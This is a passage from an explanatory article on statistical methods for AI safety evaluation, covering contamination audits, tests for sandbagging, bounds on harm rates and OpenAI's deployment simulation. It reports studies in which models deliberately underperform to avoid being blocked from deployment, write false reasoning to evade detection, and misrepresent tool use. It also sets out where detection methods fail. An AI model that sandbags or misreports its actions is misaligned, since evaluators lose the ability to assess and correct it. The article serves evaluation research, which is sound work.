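With an efficacy of 0.5 and 10% of the questions exposed, the audit needs $(2.49/0.05)^2$, or about 2,500 questions. It would need only 25 if the model had seen every question, and about 10,000 if the model had seen 5% of them. On a benchmark with 520 questions, such as AdvBench, the audit reaches 80% power only if the model has seen at least about 22% of the questions.

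An efficacy of 0.5 is realistic. Shihab and colleagues measured values between 0.46 and 0.59 after training small models on questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD, and between 1.8 and 4.6 for Wikipedia text.

The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the exact average score on unseen questions. If she has to estimate it from a control set as large as the benchmark, she needs about 5,000 questions in each. With only 250 control questions, she can't reliably detect exposure below about 31%, no matter how many benchmark questions she has.

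Shihab and colleagues tested the formula by splitting texts at random and training small models on one half. Each combination of a model and a text source was one "channel". Nine of the 12 channels passed the validity checks required before use. For example, a classifier that saw only the text had to be unable to tell the halves apart, and near-duplicates had to count as one item.

The formula failed in all nine. Its recommended audit sizes should have given 80% power but gave 1% to 74%, and were typically about 60% of the size needed. The efficacy estimates had been fairly accurate in earlier runs of the same kind, so the likely cause is the bell-curve approximation. When a score separates the texts well, the recommended audit is very small, often a few dozen items, and at that size the approximation is poor and the permutation test is cautious. The approximation should be better for an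 audit of 2,500 questions, but the experiments did not test audits of that size.

Their replacement simulates the audit. It repeatedly draws scores from one half of the calibration data, mixes seen and unseen items in the chosen proportion, and runs the actual permutation test on each simulated audit. It increases the number of items until the estimated power is safely above 80%, then checks that number on the other half of the data, along with 1.5 times and twice that number if necessary.

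This planner recommended a size for eight of the nine channels. Power in those eight was between 78.5% and 92%, and none clearly fell short of 80%. The planner recommended no size for the ninth channel, where the formula had recommended 22 items, which gave a power of 1%.

### What "no evidence of contamination" can mean

A negative result may mean that the model is clean or that the audit was too small to detect contamination. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being contaminated before the audit, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. After a negative result, the probability that the model is clean is 83% if the test had 80% power, but only 54% if it had 20% power. Readers can't tell these two cases apart unless the auditor reports the power.

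Power also depends on the form in which the model saw the questions. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of SQuAD questions in various forms, and compared it with a model trained the same way without them. Exact copies changed the scores by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and questions with their words shuffled by 0.44. By the formula, an audit for paraphrases would need about twice as many questions as one for exact copies. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect, so an audit using these scores could easily miss this contamination at any realistic size.

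A useful negative report should therefore state what fraction of the questions and what form of exposure the audit could detect, such as "this audit had an 80% chance of detecting exact copies of 10% of the questions". An auditor who wants to certify that exposure is below 10% should reverse the null, as for a safety certificate. With an efficacy of 0.5, the test again needs about 2,500 questions for a clean model to pass 80% of the time. The certificate covers only the form of exposure for which she measured the efficacy.

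To measure how well a contamination test works, an auditor needs questions she knows the model trained on and comparable ones she knows it didn't. Outsiders rarely have these for a closed model, so they usually can't say how likely their audit was to find contamination if there was any. The developer can search the training data directly, and Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

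## Can a test show that a model is sandbagging?

Unlike contamination, sandbagging makes a model's score too low. A low score can't show sandbagging by itself, because a model that lacks the ability would also score low. Psychologists face the same problem with people who may be malingering, which means feigning memory loss or a disability. One of their tests, which carries over to AI models, checks for scores so far below what guessing would produce that the person probably recognized the right answers and avoided them.

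### Scoring worse than a guesser

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell would have about a 0.1% chance of making ten straight errors.

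For an AI model, the null hypothesis is that it is guessing. If each of $n$ questions has $K$ options, a guesser gets each one right with probability $1/K$, and the p-value for a score of $x$ is

$$P(X \le x) = \sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-i}.$$

A model's score of 16 out of 50 on two-option questions has a p-value of about 0.008. A score of 18 would still be significant at the 5% level, but 19 would not.

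The test is much weaker when questions have many options, because a guesser is usually wrong anyway. With two options, five straight errors are enough for a p-value below 0.05. With ten options it takes 29, since $0.9^{28}$ is 0.052 and $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions, avoids them, and guesses on the rest. With fifty questions, the test would detect this more than 99% of the time if each question had two options, but only 40% of the time if each had ten. An evaluator with a ten-option benchmark can therefore gain a lot of power by cutting each question to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong one.

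This test misses many people who feign because they answer too carefully. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test detects 40% to 60% of feigners and clears about 95% of genuine cases. Around 40% of feigners say they picked wrong answers on purpose, but another 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

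The below-chance test can fail to flag anyone in a sample of real patients. In *From “below chance” to “a single error is one too many”*, Erdodi (2023) examined 470 patients on two memory tests, and none scored below chance. All 40 patients with dementia scored above chance, so even a score at the level of guessing was strong evidence of feigning. Clinicians can use such higher cut-offs because they know how genuine patients score. An AI evaluator would need honest reference models to set a higher cut-off, and a new model is not exchangeable with older ones.

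The feigners who score below chance may be the less sophisticated ones. In *Detecting Feigned Cognitive Impairment With Schretlen’s Malingering Scale Vocabulary and Abstraction Test*, researchers asked about half of each group of participants to feign. Significantly below-chance scores were rare (4%), except among children (47%) and forensic inpatients with an intellectual disability (50%). A model capable enough to be dangerous would probably feign more like the other adults.

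### Innocent reasons for a score below chance

A model without the relevant knowledge can still score below chance if it picks some answer positions more often than others. For example, it will do worse than random guessing if it defaults to option E and the benchmark's author rarely put the right answer there. The evaluator can rule this out by randomly shuffling the options of every question. Such a model then has exactly a $1/K$ chance of picking the right answer from $K$ options, whichever positions it tends to pick.

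Shuffling the options doesn't help when the wrong answers are misleading, because the model chooses an answer based on its content, wherever it appears. Suppose that 25 of 50 two-option questions pair the correct answer with a popular misconception, and that a non-sandbagging model gets only 20% of these right. If it guesses on the other 25, it will average 17.5 correct answers out of 50, and the test will flag it about 60% of the time.

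To rule out this explanation, the tester has to decide at random which answer is correct. A psychologist can do this in a memory test by randomly choosing which of two pictures to show the patient beforehand. An AI evaluator could hide one of two code words, chosen at random, in a long document and ask the model which one appeared. But she can't randomize the facts of chemistry or virology, so on questions about hazardous knowledge, the below-chance test depends on an assumption about the wrong answers.

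A low score can also come from mistakes in the test itself, as *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* points out for hearing tests. If the scoring program numbers the options from zero and the answer key numbers them from one, an excellent and honest model will score near zero.

### How small models underperform on request

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether language models score below chance when told to sandbag. The study used three small models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli publicly preregistered the analysis. In one prompt, Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. In another, Cacioli told them to pick the answer least likely to be correct.

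None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance under the instruction to underperform. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, where guessing would give 10%. The results for economics show how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Answering normally | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
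| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi largely failed to follow the instruction to underperform, so their results provide little evidence about what sandbagging looks like. The last column shows that both could avoid right answers, but the instruction to "underperform" didn't lead them to do so. Llama did underperform, mostly by choosing E or F, which together made up 58% of its answers.

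The benchmark's options were in a fixed order, so those letters might have held unusually attractive wrong answers. In a second preregistered study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the options of each question by a random number of places. Llama still chose E 49.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% before the rotation. With the options rotated, its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. An evaluator who looked only at the questions with the answer at A would have seen a score far below chance, even though the model was mostly ignoring the content.

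The preregistered test of individual questions gave a less clear result. Cacioli predicted that Llama would give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. On 19.7%, it chose the same content under its new letter. The clustering appears in the answers as a whole, and content still affects which questions get which letter.

Cacioli proposes detecting this kind of sandbagging by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters. The method is easy to run and needs only the answers, but the evidence comes from one model that followed one very explicit instruction. Nobody has measured how often the method would flag an honest model, and other stressful prompts might produce the same clustering. The pattern may also be fragile. The first study used the same model and questions, and always took the model's most probable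 answer, yet the model chose E only 31.8% of the time, so something else in the set-up presumably differed.

### Randomizing the cue

Orthey and colleagues tried another way to detect people who mix right and wrong answers. They asked volunteers to feign red-green colour blindness and pick the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. For 36 of the volunteers, the squares varied from faint to fully opaque, in random order. Opacity makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but a feigner may think it does. Ten of the 36 (28%) showed a significant link between opacity and correct answers, compared with 5% of simulated colour-blind people. Some did better on the vivid squares and others did worse.

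An AI evaluator can use the same idea by varying something that should not affect an honest model, such as whether a question looks like part of a test for hazardous capabilities.

Suppose an evaluator arranges 80 biology questions in 40 pairs. For each pair, she tosses a coin to decide which question carries the line "This item belongs to a hazardous-capability assessment". The other carries a line of similar length about a study guide. The null hypothesis is that the choice of line changes none of the model's answers. In 22 pairs, the model gets both questions right or both wrong. In 14 it gets only the study-guide question right, and in 4 only the assessment question, so its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower on the assessment questions. The sign-flipping test treats each of the 18 pairs with different results as a fair coin toss. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the model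 gets only the study-guide question right in 14 or more of them is 4,048/262,144, or 1.5%.

In the chemistry test, the hazardous questions might simply have been harder. This test is exact even if the two questions in a pair differ greatly in difficulty or the model saw some of them in training.

The test has reasonable power. With 70 pairs, it detects a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% nearly 80% of the time. The evaluator can also compare each question with itself by asking it both ways in separate conversations. If the label only ever turns right answers into wrong ones, 33 questions are enough for the same power. This version involves no coin flips, so its guarantee depends on exchangeability. The two answers to a question must be independent draws that would have the same distribution if the label had no effect.

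A randomization test is valid for any statistic, so instead of comparing accuracy, she could test whether the model's answers cluster on a few letters more strongly under the assessment label than under the other. This would give Cacioli's method the known false-positive rate it lacks, although the null hypothesis would be that the label has no effect, not that the model is honest.

An explicit label is a crude cue, so the evaluator may prefer to vary the style of the questions. She could write each biosecurity question in a formal version, like an exam item, and a casual one, like a chat message with slang and typing errors. Both should be open-ended, since a list of options would itself suggest a test. A coin toss again decides which question in each pair gets the formal wording. If the model does worse on the formal questions, the wording is responsible, but the versions may differ in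 more than how much they look like a test. The formal one may have lost a helpful detail, for example. The evaluator can check for a general problem with formal wording by repeating the experiment with harmless biology questions, where it should also appear. This check has no guarantee of its own, because the subject of each question was not assigned at random.

If the evaluator excludes refusals from the accuracy calculation, a label that makes the model refuse some easy questions will lower its accuracy on the rest, even though none of its remaining answers got worse. It is safer to decide how to score refusals before running the test, and to report the refusal rate under each label.

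### A cue works only if the model believes it

The randomized-cue test misses a model that underperforms under both labels. That can happen if the model recognizes every question as part of an evaluation, whatever the label. The test also misses a model that suspects a trick and answers both versions properly.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sandbagging depends on what a model believes about its task. The researchers prompted Kimi K2.6 with a hidden goal to protect, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, with or without a note saying that the task stood in for a dangerous-capability test and that high scores would count against the model. The model never sandbagged without the note, and sandbagged on 43% of the questions with it. In about half of the runs with the note, the model expressed doubt about the note in its written reasoning,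 and it then almost always answered properly.

The researchers next trained the model on invented documents that described the note's claims as true. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and remained at zero without it. An evaluator with permission to train a model could use this method to give a randomized-cue test more power. But the documents also teach the model that high scores have bad consequences, so the training might create some of the sandbagging it seems to reveal. Haroen and colleagues ran controls, mostly in a related experiment on honesty, and attribute at most a small part of the effect to this. They also say that a null result doesn't show that a model has no tendency to sandbag, because the training may have failed to change its beliefs.

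### From behaviour to intent

A rejection in a randomized-cue test is evidence that the cue affects performance, but it doesn't show that the underperformance is deliberate. The developer may have trained the model to be cautious with anything labelled hazardous. The label may have distracted the model, or the model may have treated it as a hint about what kind of answer the user wanted. Even if the underperformance is deliberate, the developer may have planned it rather than the model.

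Psychologists also need more than a test score to infer intent. *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020) defines malingering as deliberate, purposeful feigning and requires a clear external incentive, such as a disability payment. Under the 1999 version of the criteria, a case counted as only "possible" malingering if psychiatric, neurological or developmental causes could also explain it.

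Unlike a psychologist, an AI evaluator can assign the incentive at random. She could add a note to a random half of the questions saying that high scores will prevent the model's release, and a note to the other half saying that low scores will. The notes are equally long and alarming, so they should be about equally distracting. If scores are lower under the first note, the model is responding to the stated consequence of its score. That is much closer to strategic behavior than reacting to the word "hazardous" is, though a model that goes along with whatever the prompt suggests would behave the same way.

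Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used the same pair of incentives in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They had Mistral Large solve school mathematics problems after reading a developer's note. One note stated that a high score would prevent deployment, and the control note penalized low scores. With the first note, the model solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, although the main prompt asked for its best performance. Its written reasoning included a plan to give a wrong answer to stay below the limit.

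Such reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent, and *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relies on it to distinguish real sandbagging from prompt-following. The study searches the reasoning for 22 terms and also has a language model classify it. Honest reasoning about a multiple-choice question could easily contain some of these terms, such as "wrong answer" and "threshold", so the results depend heavily on the classifier. The study found that nearly all of the underperformance came with reasoning about sandbagging that seemed to cause it. But reasoning that mentions sandbagging may still be an effect of the prompt, and its absence is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. Cacioli cites an experiment in which models sandbagged without detection 16% to 36% of the time by writing false reasoning.

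### When underperformance looks like inability

The hardest case is a model that underperforms everywhere and makes the mistakes a weaker model would make. Suppose it could answer 80% of the questions but behaves exactly like an honest model that can answer 60%. Any test based on the models' answers will flag both equally often, so if it flags the honest model at most 5% of the time, it will also flag the sandbagger at most 5% of the time.

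An imperfect imitation helps the evaluator only as far as it is imperfect. Let $H$ be the distribution of the honest model's answers and $S$ that of the sandbagger's. For any test with a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$,

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \text{TV}(H, S),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $H$ and $S$ give to any one event. This helps explain why the audit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* caught most of the targeted underperformance but little of the uniform kind. A larger sample helps if the two distributions differ slightly on each question, but not if they are the same.

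To do better, the evaluator needs either an assumption about how sandbaggers behave or access to more than the model's answers. Methods that use either have no distribution-free guarantee.

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) assume a particular sandbagging strategy. Their simulated agent goes through 50 tasks that measure danger, and in each it chooses one of five actions with average danger scores from 2.4 to 78.4. If its total score reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can then act without restriction for a further period. An agent whose goal is to do harm therefore does best by holding back during the evaluation. The researchers compare it with a genuinely incapable agent, which always takes the least dangerous action.

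Both descriptions give a probability for every possible sequence of scores $r$. The test computes the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)},$$

where $f_1$ is the probability under incapability and $f_0$ the probability under sandbagging, and it declares the agent incapable if the ratio is high enough. The null hypothesis here is sandbagging. The significance level therefore limits the chance of clearing a sandbagger, as a safety certificate should, and not the chance of accusing an honest model.

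Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same level has more power if both descriptions are correct. An agent that held back in a different pattern could pass as incapable more often than the significance level allows. Even with both descriptions correct, the test gave mixed results in simulations. It separated the two agents almost perfectly with a limit of 500, but it was nearly useless with a limit of 100 and a further period of 100 steps, because the sandbagger had to choose the mildest action almost every time. That limit is so strict that, given the probabilities in the paper, even the incapable agent would reach it about 55% of the time.

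Tice and colleagues add random noise to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They increase the strength of the noise in 100 steps and repeat this with five different sets of noise. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability, so the score rises. They measure this with the improvement ratio, the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

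Models that were trying their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. When the same models were told to underperform, or trained to hide an ability until given a password, the ratios were between 1.18 and 10.3. In the experiment with the developer's note, two noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems. A classifier trained on these ratios was right 96.2% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

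These figures probably overstate how well the method works. A model that already scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, whereas one that scores 30% has much more room to improve. The honest models in the comparison were the same models at full strength, so they started from higher scores than the sandbaggers. The important comparison would be with honest models that are genuinely weak, since those are the ones an evaluator might falsely accuse of sandbagging.

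Taking the best of 500 noisy scores also inflates the ratio. Suppose noise left a model's true accuracy at two-thirds and only changed which of 30 problems it solved. If the runs were independent, the best of 500 runs would typically solve about 27 problems, for a ratio of 1.35. Chance would almost never produce a perfect score, so it doesn't explain the Mistral result, but it could explain a modest improvement on a short test.

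The p-values in the paper don't show whether an audited model is sandbagging, because they come from t-tests comparing sandbagging runs with honest runs of the same model, and an auditor has no honest run to compare with. The random noise doesn't make the method a randomization test either, since noise changes the behaviour of honest models too.

An evaluator could get an exact test by using one set of problems to find the best noisy version, then comparing that version with the original on fresh problems drawn at random from the same pool. The null hypothesis is that the noisy version is no more accurate than the original. If the noisy version solved all 30 new problems and the original solved 20, the two would differ on ten problems, all favouring the noisy version, and the p-value would be 1/1,024. Random noise is very unlikely to give a model new mathematical ability, so such a result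 would be strong evidence that the original had an ability it wasn't showing.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports mixed results for ten detection methods, with very little success for those that used only the models' outputs. Outside evaluators often have only the outputs, but they can use the randomized cue without access to the weights or a theory of how sandbaggers behave.

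## Can a test show that a harm or capability is below a threshold?

For a safety certificate, the null hypothesis is that a model's rate of harm, or its chance of completing a dangerous task, is at or above an agreed limit. An evaluator who labels each output as either harmful or harmless can test this hypothesis exactly.

### Counting harmful outputs

Suppose a model's true harm rate is $p$ and the evaluator runs $n$ independent prompts. The chance that none of them produces a harmful output is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls as $p$ rises, so of all the rates the null allows, the limit itself is the one most likely to give a clean run. If a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time at the limit, she can reject the null. The highest rate that a clean run leaves open is therefore the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

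$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This upper bound is 14% after 20 clean prompts and 1% after 299. Lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean prompts. The bound is approximately $3/n$ after $n$ clean prompts, except when $n$ is very small.

If harmful outputs do occur, she looks for the rate at which so few of them would have had only a 5% chance. With $k$ harmful outputs, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

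$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. The bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. With 299 prompts, the bound is 1% if no output is harmful and 1.6% if one is.

A model's true rate of harmful outputs must be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. With 299 prompts and a limit of 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% produces no harmful outputs, and so passes, only 22% of the time. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can allow for a few harmful outputs by planning a longer run. She can certify a rate below 1% with at most one harmful output in 473 prompts, or at most two in 628. The model with a 0.5% rate passes the 628-prompt test 39% of the time. She has to choose the length in advance, though, because extending a failed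 run until it passes would break the guarantee.

Graded harm scores between 0 and 1 need a different bound. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average of $n$ independent scores falls $t$ or more below its true value with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\mu \le \bar x + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the observed average and $\mu$ the true one. If 500 conversations average 0.02, the bound is 0.075. Hoeffding also proved a sharper version, in which the bound is the larger solution $\mu$ of

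$$\bar x \ln\frac{\bar x}{\mu} + (1-\bar x)\ln\frac{1-\bar x}{1-\mu} = \frac{\ln 20}{n}.$$

That gives 0.039, a little above the 0.034 that Clopper and Pearson's method gives for ten harmful outputs in 500. If every score is zero, the sharper version reduces to the formula for a clean run. Both versions hold for any sample size and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

### Independent trials of what?

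All these bounds require independent trials. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten paraphrases each. If a model's response depends only on the template, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials, and a clean run gives an upper bound of 9.5% instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Dependence is usually weaker than that, but it still reduces the effective number of trials. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a benchmark carries about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

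Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, checked a fault detector for false alarms. Their simulation ran about 3.5 million episodes in total, and the detector raised no false alarm in any of 54 combinations of component and operating condition. These involved only 20 distinct components, so they counted components and reported zero in 20, with an upper bound of 13.9%, under the 20% limit they had set beforehand. Counting the 54 combinations would have given a bound of 5.4%.

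Published harm rates also depend on whether the unit is a prompt or a response. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, that number could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

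The trials must also come from the population that the claim is about. Finding no harm on benchmark prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in real use, because the benchmark may never sample the harmful cases. Kaur compared two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary users. They may represent attackers better, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

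### What existing red-team suites can certify

Kaur audited eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Kaur measured only the number of prompts in each suite, so the results are a best case in which every prompt is assumed to be independent and relevant.

| True harm rate | Clean prompts needed to exclude it | Chance of a clean run with 520 prompts (AdvBench) | Chance of a clean run with 2,100 prompts (SafetyBench) |
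|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to certify a rate below 1 in 100, and none can certify a rate below 1 in 1,000. The count of seven is generous because it includes SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and does not try to draw harmful outputs from a model. XSTest, the smallest suite, measures how often models refuse harmless requests and does not try to draw harmful outputs either.

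Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. The eight suites have between 15% and 59% power.

Kaur also argues that, when harm is common enough, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. The argument compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts, a clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, and exactly one harmful output multiplies them by about 7. Kaur notes that both results favour the lower rate. Even at 0.5%, the evaluator would expect two or three harmful outputs, so the comparison is less surprising than it first sounds. It doesn't mean that a clean run can cancel out a harmful output that someone has already found.

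### When the judge makes mistakes

Few evaluators can read 30,000 outputs, so they usually have a language model judge them. Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. A model with a true harm rate of 1% will then appear to have a rate of 2.8%, and a model that is never harmful will appear to have a rate of 2%. Evaluators could not show that even the harmless model is below 1%, however much data they collected.

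Missed cases are more dangerous than false alarms because they make a model look safer than it is. If a judge never flags harmless outputs but misses half of the harmful ones, a model with a harm rate of 1.8% will appear to have a rate of 0.9%. If the threshold lies between those two rates, more data will make the test more likely to wrongly conclude that the model is below it.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of error. Let TPR be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones. If the limit on the true rate is $\alpha$, the corresponding limit on the flagged rate is

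$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

People label a small set of outputs to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. The evaluator then certifies the model if the judge's flagged rate on a large set is below $\alpha'$ by a margin that allows for sampling error in all three rates.

For rare harms this margin can be very large. Suppose the limit is 1%, the judge has the error rates above, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. With 10,000 judged outputs, $\alpha'$ is 2.8%, but the model passes only if the judge flags less than about 2.0% of them. A completely harmless model would pass only about half the time. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the FPR estimate. If people had instead labelled 299 of the model's own outputs and found none harmful, the model would have passed without a judge.

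Feng and colleagues' error control is approximate, although they describe it as a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem bounds the false-positive rate by the nominal level plus a term of unspecified size that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the underlying bell-curve approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as dangerous outputs usually are. If the labelled set contains only five harmful outputs, a judge that catches 70% of harmful outputs has a 17% chance of catching all five, in which case the formula treats its detection rate as a known 100%.

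An exact alternative is to have people check everything the judge flags, about 200 of the 10,000 outputs in the example, which removes the false flags. If they confirm none as harmful, the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 0.037%, at 97.5% confidence, on the rate of harmful outputs that the judge catches. If the judge caught 80 of 100 known harmful outputs, Clopper and Pearson's method gives a lower bound of 70.8%, also at 97.5% confidence, on the share of such outputs it catches. Dividing the first bound by the second gives an upper bound of 0.052% on the true harm rate. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with 95% confidence, provided that the harmful outputs used to test the judge resemble the ones this model would produce.

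### OpenAI's deployment simulation

An evaluator can support a claim about ordinary use by sampling from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real conversations.

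The method also makes test conversations harder for a model to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for three releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rate was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

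For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One was that simulation would forecast better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a collection of past prompts that had made models misbehave. For each of the nine categories that both methods covered, they measured how improbable each method's forecast made the observed count, and took the difference. A sign-flip test compared the average difference with the averages from all $2^9 = 512$ ways of assigning signs to the nine differences. Of these averages, 24 favoured simulation at least as strongly as the observed one, counting the observed one itself, so the p-value was 24/512, or 0.0469.

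The forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.135. Revised forecasts, registered after release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, gave 0.0059. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had made the rival method look worse than it was. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.0469. Williams and colleagues say that this final result isn't confirmatory.

Another hypothesis was that simulation would predict rates better than assuming that they stay the same as in the previous model. Over all 20 categories, the p-value was 0.6567. Simulation did better in 11 categories but much worse on calculator hacking and fabricated facts. Where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation did better in 8 of 11 categories.

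### Do nine categories count as nine trials?

Nobody randomised which forecast came from the simulation, so the sign-flip test has to assume that each difference was equally likely to favour either method, independently of the others. Independence is doubtful here because one flaw in the simulated environment could affect many categories together. In the extreme case where all nine differences always had the same sign, a method no better than its rival would win all nine half the time. Each time it did, the test would give a p-value of 1/512, so the false-positive rate would be 50%. The real dependence is surely much weaker, but nobody has measured it.

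The result also depends on only a few categories. The differences are largest for sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, and all three favour simulation in all 24 patterns. If the difference for extremism had been equally large in the other direction, the p-value would have been 88/512, or 17%. But the challenging prompts had produced no extremist content from any of the models, so the rival method had almost nothing to base a forecast on in that category.

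Even if the categories were independent, it would be unclear what population they represent, because researchers picked them by hand. A developer mostly wants to know whether the simulation will forecast the *next* release well, so the natural unit is a release. Only one release had forecasts made before anyone saw the outcomes, and a sign-flip test would need at least five such releases to reach the 5% level. Until then, the forecasting errors are more informative than the p-value.

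### How rare a new misbehaviour could they have found?

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies in real use after release. An automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind. A misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average in such a sample, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, so the chance that any of them reached this rate but appeared fewer than ten times was at most 5%.

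The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. If it missed half of them, a larger sample wouldn't help. The evidence for its sensitivity is one retrospective success, in which it found calculator hacking, a relatively common behaviour, in a simulation of GPT-5.1. The team could test the assumption by planting invented misbehaviours in a sample. If they planted 59 different kinds and the audit found them all, the zero-event formula would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such kinds.

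The measured harm rate depends on the graders as much as on the audit. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 25,000 would by itself produce a rate of 4 per 100,000, about the rate reported for self-harm. When the same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome, such errors partly cancel, so the forecast can be accurate even if the measured harm rate is wrong.

Simulating deployment reveals little about rare disasters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The sample of past conversations also left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's interface, and conversations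 with attached files. Past conversations also can't include requests that people will think of only once a more capable model exists. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

### Does AI help novices with hazardous tasks?

Some thresholds concern how much a model helps people rather than what it outputs. For example, a developer may need to show that a model doesn't give novices much help in making a biological weapon. The most direct way to measure this help, known as uplift, is to give randomly chosen participants access to the model and compare them with the rest.

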